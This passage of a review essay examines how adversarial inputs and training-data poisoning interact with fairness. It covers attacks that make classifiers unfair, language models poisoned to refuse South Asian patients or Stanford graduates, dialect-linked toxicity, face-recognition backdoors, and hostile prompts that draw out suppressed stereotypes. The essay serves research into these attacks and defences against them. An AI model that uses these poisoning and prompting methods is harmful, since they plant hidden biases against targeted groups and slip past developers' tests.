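Nanda and colleagues first tested the estimates on simple linear models, where they could calculate the exact distances. They divided five image collections into 151 groups and asked whether each group was more or less robust than the rest. Both attacks matched the exact calculation for 125 groups (83%). Smoothing matched it for 101 (67%), not much better than the half expected by chance. Most of the groups were categories of objects and animals, not groups of people.

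UTKFace, one of the two collections of faces, contains 23,708 photographs labeled by age, gender and race. The models had to assign each face to one of five age bands, and were right 66% to 71% of the time. (Nanda and colleagues consider guessing age from faces a flawed task and used it only to demonstrate the effect.) In all of the models, photographs labeled Black and those of people aged 40 to 60 tended to be less robust than the others. Photographs labeled Asian and those of children under 15 tended to be more robust. In one example, a change of size 0.5 altered the predicted age for a photograph of a Black woman, but a change of the same size did not alter the prediction for a photograph of a white man.

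The pattern did not hold for every attribute or dataset. Adience, the other face dataset, showed hardly any robustness bias between men and women. On UTKFace, the attacks and smoothing gave the same result about which groups were less robust in about three quarters of the comparisons. Since the networks misclassified about 30% of the UTKFace faces, some of the differences in σ may also reflect differences in accuracy.

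Robustness bias seems to come partly from the data, because several groups were weak in every network, and partly from the model, because others, such as people over 60, were weak in only some networks. The bias also appears early. After one pass through the training data, its direction already matched the final one in 637 of 755 comparisons with one attack and 621 with the other. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, showed some bias at that stage, whereas one trained only on faces was still performing at chance level. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) lists similar explanations from later studies, which attribute unequal robustness to how features are distributed across groups, differences in difficulty between classes, and pre-training.

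An attack on the inputs can also widen the gaps that ordinary fairness measures do detect. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) attacked two models trained on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The attack widened the gap between how often the models predicted a high income for men and for women. Adversarial training removed 86% to 90% of that increase. *FairSAM* (2025) points out that most research on unequal robustness concerns attacks, so much less is known about ordinary damage such as blur.

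### Poisoning aimed at unfairness

In the attacks above, someone alters an input after training. An attacker who can poison the training data can change the model itself. Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker wanted to lower accuracy, which a developer is likely to notice. In 2020, two research groups studied attackers who want to make the model unfair instead.

*Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) describes a poisoning attack on fairness as two nested optimization problems. The developer chooses the model with the lowest loss on training data that includes the attacker's additions. The attacker anticipates this and tries to find additions that will make the resulting model treat two groups as differently as possible. In the paper's illustration, a few added points tilt the decision boundary slightly, so that more members of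 a disadvantaged group receive the unfavorable decision and more members of the advantaged group receive the favorable one. An attacker who knows the training data and the model can calculate the additions directly, while one without that knowledge can calculate them using a substitute model trained on similar data.

Solans and colleagues tried this on COMPAS, a set of records on 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida. The task is to predict whether a person will be rearrested within two years. Both versions of the attack reduced the model's fairness more than its accuracy. The version prepared on a substitute model became erratic once poisoned records exceeded about 20%, and the model then lost enough accuracy for a developer to notice. Poison designed for logistic regression also worked well against several other types of model, but had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

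*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) suggests two motives for attacking a model's fairness. Someone might profit from skewed credit decisions, or might want to discredit a government agency by making its model look unfair. The paper tests two methods on COMPAS, a German credit dataset and a survey of drug use, with gender as the protected attribute. One adds mislabeled records close to those of real people in the same group, so that the model learns the wrong answer for people like them. The other strengthens the statistical link between gender and the model's decisions, and it did the most damage to fairness. Some of the tests gave the attacker a large advantage, with as many poisoned records as clean ones.

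Both groups of researchers found that an attack built to reduce accuracy does far less damage to fairness. Van, Du and colleagues (2021) report results for COMPAS in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*. They added 211 poisoned records to 2,111 clean ones and trained a model with a method that limits unfairness. The table shows the equalized-odds gap between Black and white defendants, which is the larger of the two differences in their error rates.

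| Poisoned records | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 10.8 points |
| Labels flipped at random | 93.5% | 6.2 points |
| Attack aimed at accuracy | 82.8% | 6.3 points |
| Attack aimed at fairness | 90.8% | 19.5 points |

The attack aimed at fairness nearly doubled the gap and lowered accuracy by about four points. The attack aimed at accuracy lowered accuracy three times as much but narrowed the gap. A developer who monitored only accuracy would therefore see a smaller drop from the attack that did more harm to fairness.

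These numbers come from favorable conditions. Van and colleagues removed the 40% of records that were hardest to classify from the clean training data and the test data, which helps explain the high accuracy, and they tested on only 528 people. The contrast between the two kinds of attack isn't absolute either. Of three older accuracy attacks in the same comparison, one widened the gap, to 13.6 points. (Their evidence on whether a stricter fairness constraint makes a model easier to poison is mixed.)

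### Why some groups are easier to poison

Attackers may find it easier to make a model fail some groups than others. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) cites an earlier experiment by Jagielski and colleagues on ten groups from the Adult census data, in which the loss of accuracy differed between groups by as much as 44%.

To find out why, Rose and colleagues attacked thousands of groups. They defined each group in the Adult data by up to three attributes, such as occupation, sex and relationship status, and included only people who earned $50,000 or less. They then looked for the smallest amount of poisoned data that would make a linear model misclassify at least half the group.

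Two of the groups were women in clerical jobs. They were similar in size, and the unpoisoned model classified both perfectly. They differed only in relationship status, which the census recorded as "not in family" for one and "unmarried" for the other. The attack on the first group needed poison equal to 7% of the training data (about 1,100 records), while the attack on the second needed 2% (about 310 records).

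The best predictor of how much poisoned data an attacker would need was a measure Rose and colleagues call the loss difference. To compute it, one looks for the model that best fits the clean training data among those that get at least half the group wrong, then measures how much worse it fits those data than the original model. A small difference means that a model can get much of the group wrong and remain accurate for almost everyone else. Neither the group's size nor the original model's accuracy on it predicted how much poisoned data was needed.

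A linear model with two-dimensional data illustrates this, because its boundary is a straight line. If a group lies at the edge of the data, an attacker can move the line past it without misclassifying anyone else. If other people with the same correct answer surround the group, moving the line misclassifies some of them too. Their training examples counteract the move, so the attacker must add more poisoned data.

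A group's distance from the boundary is therefore not enough to predict how susceptible it is to poisoning. In one of Rose and colleagues' synthetic datasets, two groups of similar size lay about equally far from the boundary, and the original model classified both perfectly, yet one took twice as much poison to attack as the other. A developer who measured only robustness bias could miss this difference. A group close to the boundary may be easy to attack through altered inputs but hard to poison, because its neighbors keep the boundary from moving.

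How easily a group can be poisoned also depends on the task. On a hard task, where classes overlap heavily, nearly every group may be easy to poison. In one such synthetic dataset, even the most resistant group that Rose and colleagues illustrate needed poison equal to only 3.5% of the training data. On an easy task, where classes are well separated, the differences between groups can be large. In a synthetic dataset of this kind, their examples ranged from just over 5% to just under 36%.

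Rose and colleagues found one visible characteristic that partly predicts which groups are easier to poison. Among groups of similar size that the model classified perfectly, a group tended to be easier to poison if many people with the same attributes earned more than $50,000, since their records already pulled the model toward the answer the attacker wanted. But groups with nearly the same share of high earners still varied widely in how easy they were to poison, so anyone who wants to know which groups are exposed probably has to simulate the attack on each of them. These experiments used only linear models, so we don't know whether the loss difference predicts as much for deep networks.

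### Language models, faces and recommendations

An attacker can bias a language model by teaching it to refuse certain people. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) added examples of unjustified refusals to the data used to teach a model which requests to decline, then built applications on the poisoned models.

ChatDoctor is an open-source medical chatbot that asks patients for their ethnicity when they log in. With 1% of its data poisoned, it refused to answer 23% of the questions when the patient was South Asian, but very few of the same questions when the patient had another ethnicity. Another application summarized résumés and then judged whether each candidate suited a job. With 1% of its data poisoned to target Stanford University, it rejected 27% of suitable candidates from Stanford. When Al Mamun and colleagues put the names of other universities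 on the same résumés, it rejected 2%.

The poisoned models remained about as helpful on other subjects and still refused harmful requests, so a developer running the usual tests would have little reason to suspect them. The damage also survived some later training. Al Mamun and colleagues measured ChatDoctor's refusals after training the poisoned model on 10,000 doctor-patient exchanges. But they tested small open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for the much larger systems in wide use in 2026.

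Data poisoning can also link harmful answers to the way people write. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) trained models on prompts in African American Vernacular English paired with demeaning answers. They then gave the models equivalent prompts in that dialect and in Standard American English, and used an automatic classifier to score how toxic the answers were. The table shows the scores for two versions of Llama 3.2, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

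| Training examples | 1 billion: African American / Standard | 3 billion: African American / Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 clean | 0.60 / 0.30 | 5.30 / 0.80 |
| About 4,000 clean, 200 poisoned | 23.84 / 11.5 | 35.07 / 4.47 |
| 15,000 clean, 200 poisoned | 66.1 / 7.40 | 2.43 / 1.82 |

These results suggest that poisoning can produce a dialect gap, but they are too erratic to establish how much poison it takes or whether model size increases the harm. In the second row, a small amount of poison appears to harm speakers of one dialect much more than others. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but in the third row the smaller model became far more toxic, while the larger one scored below its own unpoisoned level.

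Poisoning a face recognition model can plant a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that a particular trigger activates. *FIDA* (2026) used facial features such as glasses, lip color and eyebrow shape as triggers, and found that the attack's success varied across the five race groups in UTKFace. It also raises the problem that some people naturally have the trigger and could set off the backdoor without knowing it exists. The share of people who have it may differ by age, culture or skin tone, but the experiments did not measure how often people would set off the backdoor by accident.

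Recommendation systems learn from their users' behavior, which exposes them to another kind of attack. The attack in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) creates fake user profiles, choosing each one's gender and the items it interacts with, so that the system becomes less fair when its operator next retrains it.

### Would a real attacker have the access?

A skeptic may object that these experiments assume attackers have access and knowledge they seldom have. Van and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker can access the training data and knows which fairness constraint the developer uses. *Spattack* (2025), itself a paper on poisoning recommendation systems, similarly criticizes some earlier attacks for requiring users' complete interaction histories, which an outsider usually cannot see.

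The objection is much stronger against some of the attacks than others. Creating a fake profile takes no special access to a recommendation system. Rose and colleagues note that spammers can influence the data that spam filters learn from simply by sending email. In Al Mamun and colleagues' main scenario, the attacker never touches the developer's data, but trains a small add-on for a language model and uploads it to a public site, where a developer may download it. Al Mamun and colleagues also simulated ten organizations training one model together, and found that a single malicious participant could make the shared model refuse about 59% of requests on the targeted topics.

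An attacker may not need to poison a model that is already biased. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes an attack that exploits a trained model's demographic biases without access to its training data or parameters.

The same damage can occur without an attacker. Solans and colleagues point out that a developer may sample the training data in a skewed way, or that the people labeling photographs may make systematic mistakes about faces of a certain skin color. The attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) relabels some chest X-rays that show pneumonia as normal, but only for one group of patients, such as women aged 20 to 40. A hospital whose doctors overlooked pneumonia more often in these women would produce the same kind of labels by accident, and the model would learn the same bias from them.

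Large gaps can arise without any known attack. *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays, and in every collection the models detected disease more reliably in some groups than in others. The differences were smallest in models trained on all three collections together, which suggests that the makeup of a single hospital's data contributes to the problem. In Rose and colleagues' census experiment, the unpoisoned model was wrong about at least half the members of 1,602 of the 4,338 groups.

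Still, accidental errors are equivalent to an attack only if they follow a pattern. In Van and colleagues' experiment, flipping labels at random narrowed the gap between Black and white defendants, whereas about the same number of carefully chosen changes nearly doubled it. Errors spread evenly over a dataset may therefore do little harm to fairness. Errors concentrated in one group are more dangerous, and they may affect far more than the 10% of records that the attacker controlled in that experiment. Some skews in the data also matter less than others. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found no significant correlation between a group's share of the disease cases and how well the models detected disease in that group.

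A developer can look for both kinds of damage by comparing error rates between groups, but only if the test labels are sound. *Hidden in Plain Sight* left its test images untouched, but a hospital that tested its model against its own doctors' diagnoses would miss the bias. So would a company that tested Amazon's hiring tool against recruiters' decisions. Deliberate attacks are harder to find because the attacker may target a group that nobody thought to test, such as the graduates of one university.

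## When a repair for one failure worsens another

The position of a model's decision boundary affects both how many errors the model makes for each group and how easily an attacker can change its answers. Moving the boundary to make error rates more equal across groups can therefore make the model easier to attack, and moving it to resist attacks can make error rates less equal.

### Two groups and one threshold

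Tran and colleagues prove this for a case simple enough to work out by hand. The formulas below follow theirs, with invented numbers.

A classifier uses a single score to predict which of two equally common groups a person belongs to. Scores in the narrow group follow a bell curve centered at −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and scores in the wide group follow one centered at +1 with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier assigns scores below a threshold t to the narrow group and scores above t to the wide group. An attacker can move any score by up to 0.2.

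Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve (center 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z. The error rates are then:

Narrow group: 1 − Φ(t + 1)

Wide group: Φ((t − 1)/2)

A developer who cares only about accuracy wants the lowest average of the two. This occurs where the two bell curves have the same height, because anywhere else a small move of the threshold would correct more people than it misclassified. Setting the heights equal gives:

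Natural threshold: 3t² + 10t + 3 − 8 ln 2 = 0, so t ≈ 0.24

A developer who wants accuracy parity needs equal error rates, so the threshold must lie the same number of standard deviations from each center:

Fair threshold: t + 1 = (1 − t)/2, so t ≈ −0.33

A developer who wants the lowest robust error has to assume that every score moves 0.2 in the wrong direction. This has the same effect as moving the centers to −0.8 and +0.8, and the first calculation becomes:

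Robust threshold: 3t² + 8t + 1.92 − 8 ln 2 = 0, so t ≈ 0.39

| Threshold | Narrow group's error | Wide group's error | Average error | Average robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.24) | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% | 27.0% |
| Fair (−0.33) | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 30.3% |
| Robust (0.39) | 8.2% | 38.1% | 23.1% | 26.8% |

The natural threshold already favors the narrow group. The robust threshold widens the gap between the groups from 24 to 30 percentage points and lowers the robust error by less than 0.2 points. The fair threshold closes the gap but raises the robust error by 3.3 points. About two thirds of that increase is a loss of ordinary accuracy, and the rest is a rise in boundary error from 4.0% to 5.0%.

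The two repairs move the threshold in opposite directions because the narrow group's scores lie close together. A threshold near those scores puts many people within an attacker's reach, so the robustness repair moves it away from them, to where the wide group's scores are spread more thinly. The fairness repair has to move it toward the narrow group, because only more errors there can balance the errors in the wide group.

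Tran and colleagues also prove that the fair threshold has the smallest average distance to the data of any threshold between the two centers. If two equally common groups have equal error rates, half of all people fall on each side of the threshold. The threshold is therefore the median score, which is the point with the smallest average distance to all the scores.

The fair threshold does not stay fair under attack. When an attacker moves every score by 0.2, the error rate is 32.0% in the narrow group and 28.5% in the wide group.

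The size of the conflict depends on the data and the attack. If both groups had the same spread, all three thresholds would be 0 and there would be no conflict. If the attacker could move scores by 0.3, the robust threshold would rise to 0.48 and the gap between the groups would grow to 33 points.

### Adversarial training and the hardest classes

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found a similar widening in deep networks. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs divided equally into ten classes, and trained one network normally and another on attacked images. The table shows the two classes with the highest errors under ordinary training and the two with the lowest.

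| Class | Error, ordinary training | Error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the figure for cats after adversarial training as 32.8% or 33.8%. Without adversarial training, the attack succeeded on every image in all four classes. Adversarial training therefore reduced ordinary accuracy most for cats and protected them least. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern with a different network, dataset, defence and kind of attack.

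The gap in error rate between cats and cars grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. The ratio of the two rates did not grow, because both roughly tripled. But the difference seems the better measure of harm here because it reflects the number of added mistakes, which was 235 for every 1,000 cats and 43 for every 1,000 cars.

The threshold example explains only part of this, because the robust threshold lowered one group's error rate, whereas all four of these CIFAR-10 classes got worse. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates two effects. A robust classifier must give less weight to features that an attacker can easily reverse, which tends to lower accuracy for every class. With less evidence, it also relies more on which class is more common, which hurts the rarer class.

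In one example, a classifier can use four strong features and 48 weak ones, and one class is about seven times as common as the other. The most accurate rule uses all 52 features and has an error rate below 0.1% in both classes. The most robust rule has to ignore the weak features. Its error rate stays below 0.1% in the common class but rises to 50% in the rare one.

Rarity can't explain why networks classify cats poorly on CIFAR-10, because all its classes are equally common. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020), Benz, Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause, following a plan they wrote before the experiments. They first varied the network. If a quirk of one design were responsible, different designs should have different weak classes. But the pattern of strong and weak classes was nearly the same in every network, with a similarity above 0.93 on a scale where 1 means identical.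 Changing the training settings made even less difference.

The remaining possible cause was the data. Networks mostly confuse cats with dogs, and on a related dataset with 100 classes they mostly confused classes of the same general type, such as different kinds of people. So a class seems to be hard when it looks like another class, and adversarial training makes it harder. But this explanation rests on correlations, because Benz and colleagues did not test whether removing dogs from the data improved performance on cats.

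Cats were the weakest class under attack, but dogs were the weakest under most kinds of natural damage to the images, such as frost. A developer who protected the class most vulnerable to attack could therefore fail to protect the one most vulnerable to bad weather.

### Fairness constraints that help an attacker

Tran and colleagues tested the opposite direction by training networks on the UTKFace photographs with a penalty for differences between each group's loss and the overall loss. As they increased the penalty, the accuracy gaps between groups shrank, but the networks made more errors overall and their inputs appeared to lie closer to the decision boundary. Under attack, networks trained with the penalty had a boundary error up to 9% larger than those trained without it.

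The attack results are better evidence than the distances to the decision boundary, which Tran and colleagues estimated from the difference between the network's two highest confidence scores. A fairness penalty could make a network less confident without bringing the boundary closer.

They trace part of the problem to the usual loss functions, which have no upper limit. A misclassified person far from the boundary can have a very large loss, and a penalty on group differences makes the model give even more weight to such people. They propose using the ramp loss, which can't exceed 1. If a model gives a score of −3 to someone whose score should be positive, the common logistic loss is about 3.05, while the ramp loss is 1. In their experiments, fair models trained with the ramp loss had lower natural and boundary errors than those trained with the usual loss.

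Fairness constraints can also help an attacker who poisons the training data. In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied equalized odds, which compares error rates between groups separately for each correct label. This divides the training data into cells, one for each combination of group and label. Small cells count as much as large ones in the comparison, so each record in a small cell has more influence.

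Suppose a lender has 2,000 clean records, with 60 in the smallest cell, and the model gets six of those 60 wrong. An attacker adds 200 records to that cell, and the model gets them all wrong. They make up 9% of the training data, so they might have little effect on ordinary training. But they raise the cell's error rate from 10% to 79%, and equalized odds requires the other group's error rate for the same label to match it. The model can satisfy the constraint by fitting the attacker's records, making more mistakes about the other group, or both.

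Chang and colleagues found this pattern in the COMPAS records on offenders. Their most effective attack put most of the poisoning data in the smallest cell. In one version, the attacker could only choose which real records to add, with their original labels. The table shows the equalized-odds gap between Black and white defendants on clean test data when the added records amounted to 10% of the clean ones.

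| Largest gap allowed in training | Gap without attack | Gap with attack |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 21 points | 26 points |
| 10 points | 11 points | 29 points |
| 1 point | 6 points | 37 points |
| 0 | 7 points | 53 points |

The stricter the fairness constraint, the less fair the model became under attack, and accuracy fell too. When the added records reached 20%, the constrained models were barely more accurate than always giving the most common answer. The attack hurt the minority more than the majority when there was no constraint, but the constraint reversed this because it lowered accuracy for the majority to match the damaged cell.

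As in other poisoning experiments, the attacker had strong advantages. It knew the clean training data, the type of model and the fairness constraint. Chang and colleagues also removed the hardest cases from the clean data and let the attacker use them. Van and colleagues' mixed results on stricter constraints are another reason not to assume that every fair model is this fragile.

### Defences that discard unusual data

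Some defences discard or shrink any data that look unusual, on the theory that poisoned data will look unusual. But honest data from a minority may also look unusual.

One common way to filter outliers is to train a model, discard the examples it gets badly wrong, and train again on the rest. In the threshold example, suppose the filter drops every score more than 1 unit on the wrong side of the natural threshold. It removes 19% of the wide group and 1% of the narrow group. If the developer cleans the test data the same way, the wide group's error rate will appear to be 20% instead of 35%.

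A filter can also entrench a shortcut. In the earlier chest X-ray example, a filter that discarded the drain rule's errors would remove 2% of group A and 40% of group B. The rule would then fit all the remaining images, so a model could classify them correctly without learning what a collapsed lung looks like.

A similar problem arises in federated learning, in which several organizations train one model without pooling their data. Each organization calculates a change to the model's parameters from its own records, and a server averages the changes. A single malicious participant can shift the average a long way, so some servers use robust aggregation, for example by taking the median instead. Suppose eight hospitals send a change of +1 for some parameter. A ninth, which mostly treats patients from a minority, sends −4, and so does an attacker. The average is 0 and the median is +1. The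 median removes the influence of both the attacker and the ninth hospital, and the server can't distinguish them from the numbers alone.

Gradient clipping is a step in differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. The training algorithm computes a gradient for each record, which indicates how to change the parameters to reduce the loss on that record. It then clips, or shortens, any gradient longer than a set limit and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. Clipping also limits the damage that one poisoned record can do.

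However, the people a model serves worst often have the largest gradients. Suppose 90 people from the majority each pull a parameter up by 1, and 10 people from a minority each pull it down by 10. Without clipping, the total is −10 and the parameter moves in the minority's direction. If each pull is clipped to a size of at most 1, the total is +80 and the parameter moves in the majority's direction. Tran and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on this consequence, *Differential privacy has disparate impact on model accuracy*, by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov.

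A developer might try to avoid these problems by filtering within each group, so that the filter compares minority records only with one another. This would protect honest minority records if the poison were thinly spread, but it could fail against Chang and colleagues' attack. In the lender example, 200 of the 260 records in the smallest cell came from the attacker, so the 60 honest ones would be the outliers.

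### How general the conflict is

In the threshold example, a person's group is the same as their correct label. The proofs by Tran, Xu and Hu and their colleagues all assume this, and so do the CIFAR-10 experiments, where the groups are image classes such as cats. But fairness usually concerns protected groups such as men and women, each of which includes people with every correct label.

In a slightly different version of the example, making the classifier robust leaves the gap unchanged. Suppose each of the two groups contains equal numbers of healthy and ill people, and the classifier has to detect illness. In both groups, healthy people score around −1 and ill people around +1, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. By symmetry, the natural and robust thresholds are now both 0, so the error rates stay at 16% in the first group and 31% in the second.

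Equalizing the error rates still does harm in this version. It requires a threshold of about 1.5 (or −1.5), which gives both groups an error rate of 35%, higher than either group's rate at a threshold of 0. The average robust error rises from 28% to 39%, but the boundary error falls from 4.5% to 3.2%. All of the harm therefore comes from wrong answers on unaltered scores, not from the greater exposure to attack that Tran and colleagues describe.

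Real data with real protected groups give a similar result. Rivas and Frank trained models on the Adult census records, combining adversarial training with a limit on the difference between men's and women's average predicted chance of a high income. They never gave the models sex as an input. The table shows results for their two types of model under the strongest attack, with the middle of five limits.

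| Model and training | Accuracy | Gap in high-income predictions | Correct answers the attack reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 64.1% | 23.9 points | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression, adversarial | 71.9% | 19.2 points | 2.4% |
| Logistic regression, adversarial with limit | 67.3% | 9.2 points | 1.9% |
| Small network, ordinary | 62.8% | 24.2 points | 18.6% |
| Small network, adversarial | 74.2% | 18.9 points | 3.3% |
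| Small network, adversarial with limit | 71.1% | 9.6 points | 3.0% |

The limit halved the gap and lowered accuracy (the average of the accuracy on high earners and on low earners) by three to five points, but it did not make the remaining correct answers easier to attack. Adversarial training alone barely changed the gap on unaltered data, from 19 points to about 18.

The results look less favorable on another measure of fairness. Among actual high earners, the adversarially trained models recognized men more often than women, by 16 percentage points in one model and 10 in the other. With the limit, they recognized women more often, by 3 and 10 points. Rivas and Frank prove that two groups can receive positive predictions at equal rates and still have a gap of any size on this measure. Suppose half the people in each group earn a high income. A model could predict a high income for 60%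 of the high earners and none of the low earners in one group, and for 60% of the low earners and none of the high earners in the other. It would then predict a high income for 30% of each group.

These experiments are limited because the models were small, the attack could change only six numerical fields, and each result is an average of three runs. Rivas and Frank also cite an earlier study in which adversarial training increased a measure of unfairness on the same census data.

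The effect of robustness on the accuracy gap between a common and a rare class also depends on how the data are distributed. Hu and colleagues proved that robustness widens the gap when both classes follow bell curves. They then analysed a distribution in which extreme values are much more frequent. If one class was common enough, the natural and the robust classifier both assigned every example to it, so robustness made no difference to the gap. If the classes were far enough apart, robustness narrowed the gap. In their experiments, as they made one class rarer, the extra gap from adversarial training grew on a collection of handwritten digits but shrank to almost nothing on CIFAR-10.

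The proofs also assume a linear rule, which can only shift or tilt its boundary. A deep network can bend its boundary around a group, so it may be able to avoid a conflict that a single threshold can't. Experiments show that deep networks often have this conflict, but no proof described here shows that it is unavoidable for them.

*On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (Chai, Jang and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this, because it concludes that robustness of fairness and robustness of accuracy strengthen each other. An earlier paper, *To be Robust and to be Fair* (Chai and Wang, 2023), sets out the argument. It considers an attacker who alters inputs to make a model unfair, by raising scores in the advantaged group and lowering them in the disadvantaged one. An attacker who wants wrong answers raises scores for people whose correct answer is negative and lowers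 them for people whose correct answer is positive.

The two attacks coincide for people in the advantaged group who should get a negative answer and people in the disadvantaged group who should get a positive one. Training against either attack therefore protects these people against both. For everyone else, the two attacks push in opposite directions. Chai and Wang cover these cases by assuming the model responds similarly to similar inputs, so protecting one person partly protects others with similar inputs. The guarantee weakens as the inputs become less similar.

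In experiments on four datasets, adversarial training made fairness more stable under attack, while a fairness method without adversarial training did not. In the most striking case, an attack on a model trained on celebrity photographs raised the difference between younger and older people in one accuracy measure from 3 to 86 points.

But these results concern whether an attack can change a model's fairness, not how fair the model is to begin with. The robust threshold in the first example has a gap of 30 points both on unaltered scores and under attack, so the gap is large but stable. The fair threshold has no gap on unaltered scores but a gap of 3.5 points under attack. Chai and Wang's findings are therefore compatible with those of Xu and Tran, because adversarial training can stop an attacker from widening a gap and still leave or create a large one.

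### Methods that pursue both goals

Xu and colleagues' fair robust learning method starts from an adversarially trained network and repeatedly measures each class's errors on held-out images. If a class has too many ordinary errors, the method gives it more weight in training. If too many of its images lie near the decision boundary, the method trains that class against larger attacks. Extra weight alone was not enough in the second case, because it reduced the class's boundary error but raised its ordinary error.

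The table compares standard adversarial training with the version that uses both adjustments. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and method | Average error | Worst-class error | Average robust error | Worst-class robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10, fair robust learning | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |
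| SVHN, standard | 9.4% | 19.8% | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| SVHN, fair robust learning | 7.7% | 12.8% | 43.9% | 64.0% |

On SVHN every measure improved, and on CIFAR-10 only the average error got worse. So standard adversarial training had not achieved the best available trade-off, and a developer could reduce both problems at once. The method was meant to keep every class within five points of the average, but on the CIFAR-10 test images the worst class's ordinary error was still almost ten points above it.

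Other results show a larger trade-off. Benz and colleagues gave more weight to classes with below-average accuracy. Under attack, this cut the gap between the worst class, cats, and the average from more than 30 points to about 15, but average accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. Accuracy on cats rose by only about seven points, so much of the reduction in the gap came from other classes getting worse. In a separate test without adversarial training, giving cats 100 times the normal weight raised their accuracy to 97.0% but lowered overall accuracy to 60.9%.

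In *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability*, a later version of the 2022 paper, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler combination of adversarial training and a fairness penalty on the face photographs. More robustness still came with many more ordinary errors. They take this to suggest that adding both goals to training, as Xu and colleagues do, may not reduce the trade-off much. However, they left out the larger attacks for weak classes, the part of Xu's method that helped robustness most.

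Researchers have since tried many ways to help the worst class. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) lists methods that adjust attack strength for each class, penalize differences between classes, or train directly for the worst one. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) uses a table of how often a model under attack mistakes each class for another. It proves an upper limit on the worst class's robust error that depends partly on a single number computed from this table, then trains the network to keep that number small. This raised the worst class's accuracy under attack on several datasets. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) does something similar for randomized smoothing.

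Even so, it is common for published models with greater overall robustness to have wider gaps between classes. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, examined 22 robust image classifiers from a public ranking, using a guaranteed minimum for the size of change needed to fool each one. Cats were the weakest class in 76% of the CIFAR-10 models, and the models with higher overall robustness tended to have a wider range between their strongest and weakest classes. *FERD* (2025) goes further, stating that greater overall robustness "inevitably leads to significant class-wise performance discrepancies", but "inevitably" is too strong given Xu's results on SVHN and Hu's on data with many extreme values.

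Part of that last result may come from how they measured the range. If every class in a model became twice as robust, the range would also double, although no class would have fallen behind in relative terms. They also compared different models, so the result doesn't show that making a particular model more robust would make its classes less equal.

The study by Shah and colleagues also doesn't show what happens in the largest models of 2026, because the training methods it names date from 2021 or earlier and all 22 models sort images into fixed classes. The other experiments in this section used image classifiers or small models of tabular data, so they don't show whether adversarial training has the same effect on large language models or on models that combine images and text.

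## Biased output drawn from language models by hostile prompts

Developers can make a language model give fewer biased answers without removing the bias behind them. A model learns stereotypes from the internet text it is first trained on, and later training rewards answers that don't repeat them. This later training may weaken the stereotypes, or it may only teach the model not to express them. If the stereotypes remain, hostile prompts that overcome the later training can draw them out, so the model's fairness depends on its adversarial resilience.

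### Removed or only suppressed

Suppose a user tells a language model that a man and a woman have applied for an engineering job, then asks which of them is bad at math. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The model in effect gives each possible answer a score, and an answer's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. In this invented example, early training has left "the woman" with a score of 2, and "the man" and "nobody can tell" with scores of 0.

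One developer raises the score of "can't tell" to 6 and leaves the stereotype alone. Another does the same but also lowers "the woman" to 0. An attacker then finds a prompt that brings "can't tell" back down to 0:

| Model and prompt | "The woman" | "The man" | "Can't tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias suppressed, ordinary prompt | 1.8% | 0.2% | 98.0% |
| Bias removed, ordinary prompt | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
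| Bias suppressed, hostile prompt | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Bias removed, hostile prompt | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

An ordinary test would hardly distinguish the two models. Under attack, both often name someone, but only the model with the suppressed bias names the woman far more often than the man. A rise in wrong answers under attack therefore does not by itself show a hidden bias, because the attack may only have made the model guess.

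Even consistently biased output can mislead if the prompt tells the model to play a bigot. Any capable model could do that, since it needs information about stereotypes to recognize them or explain what is wrong with them. Removing that information completely may therefore be undesirable as well as difficult.

### Bias tests with hostile prompts

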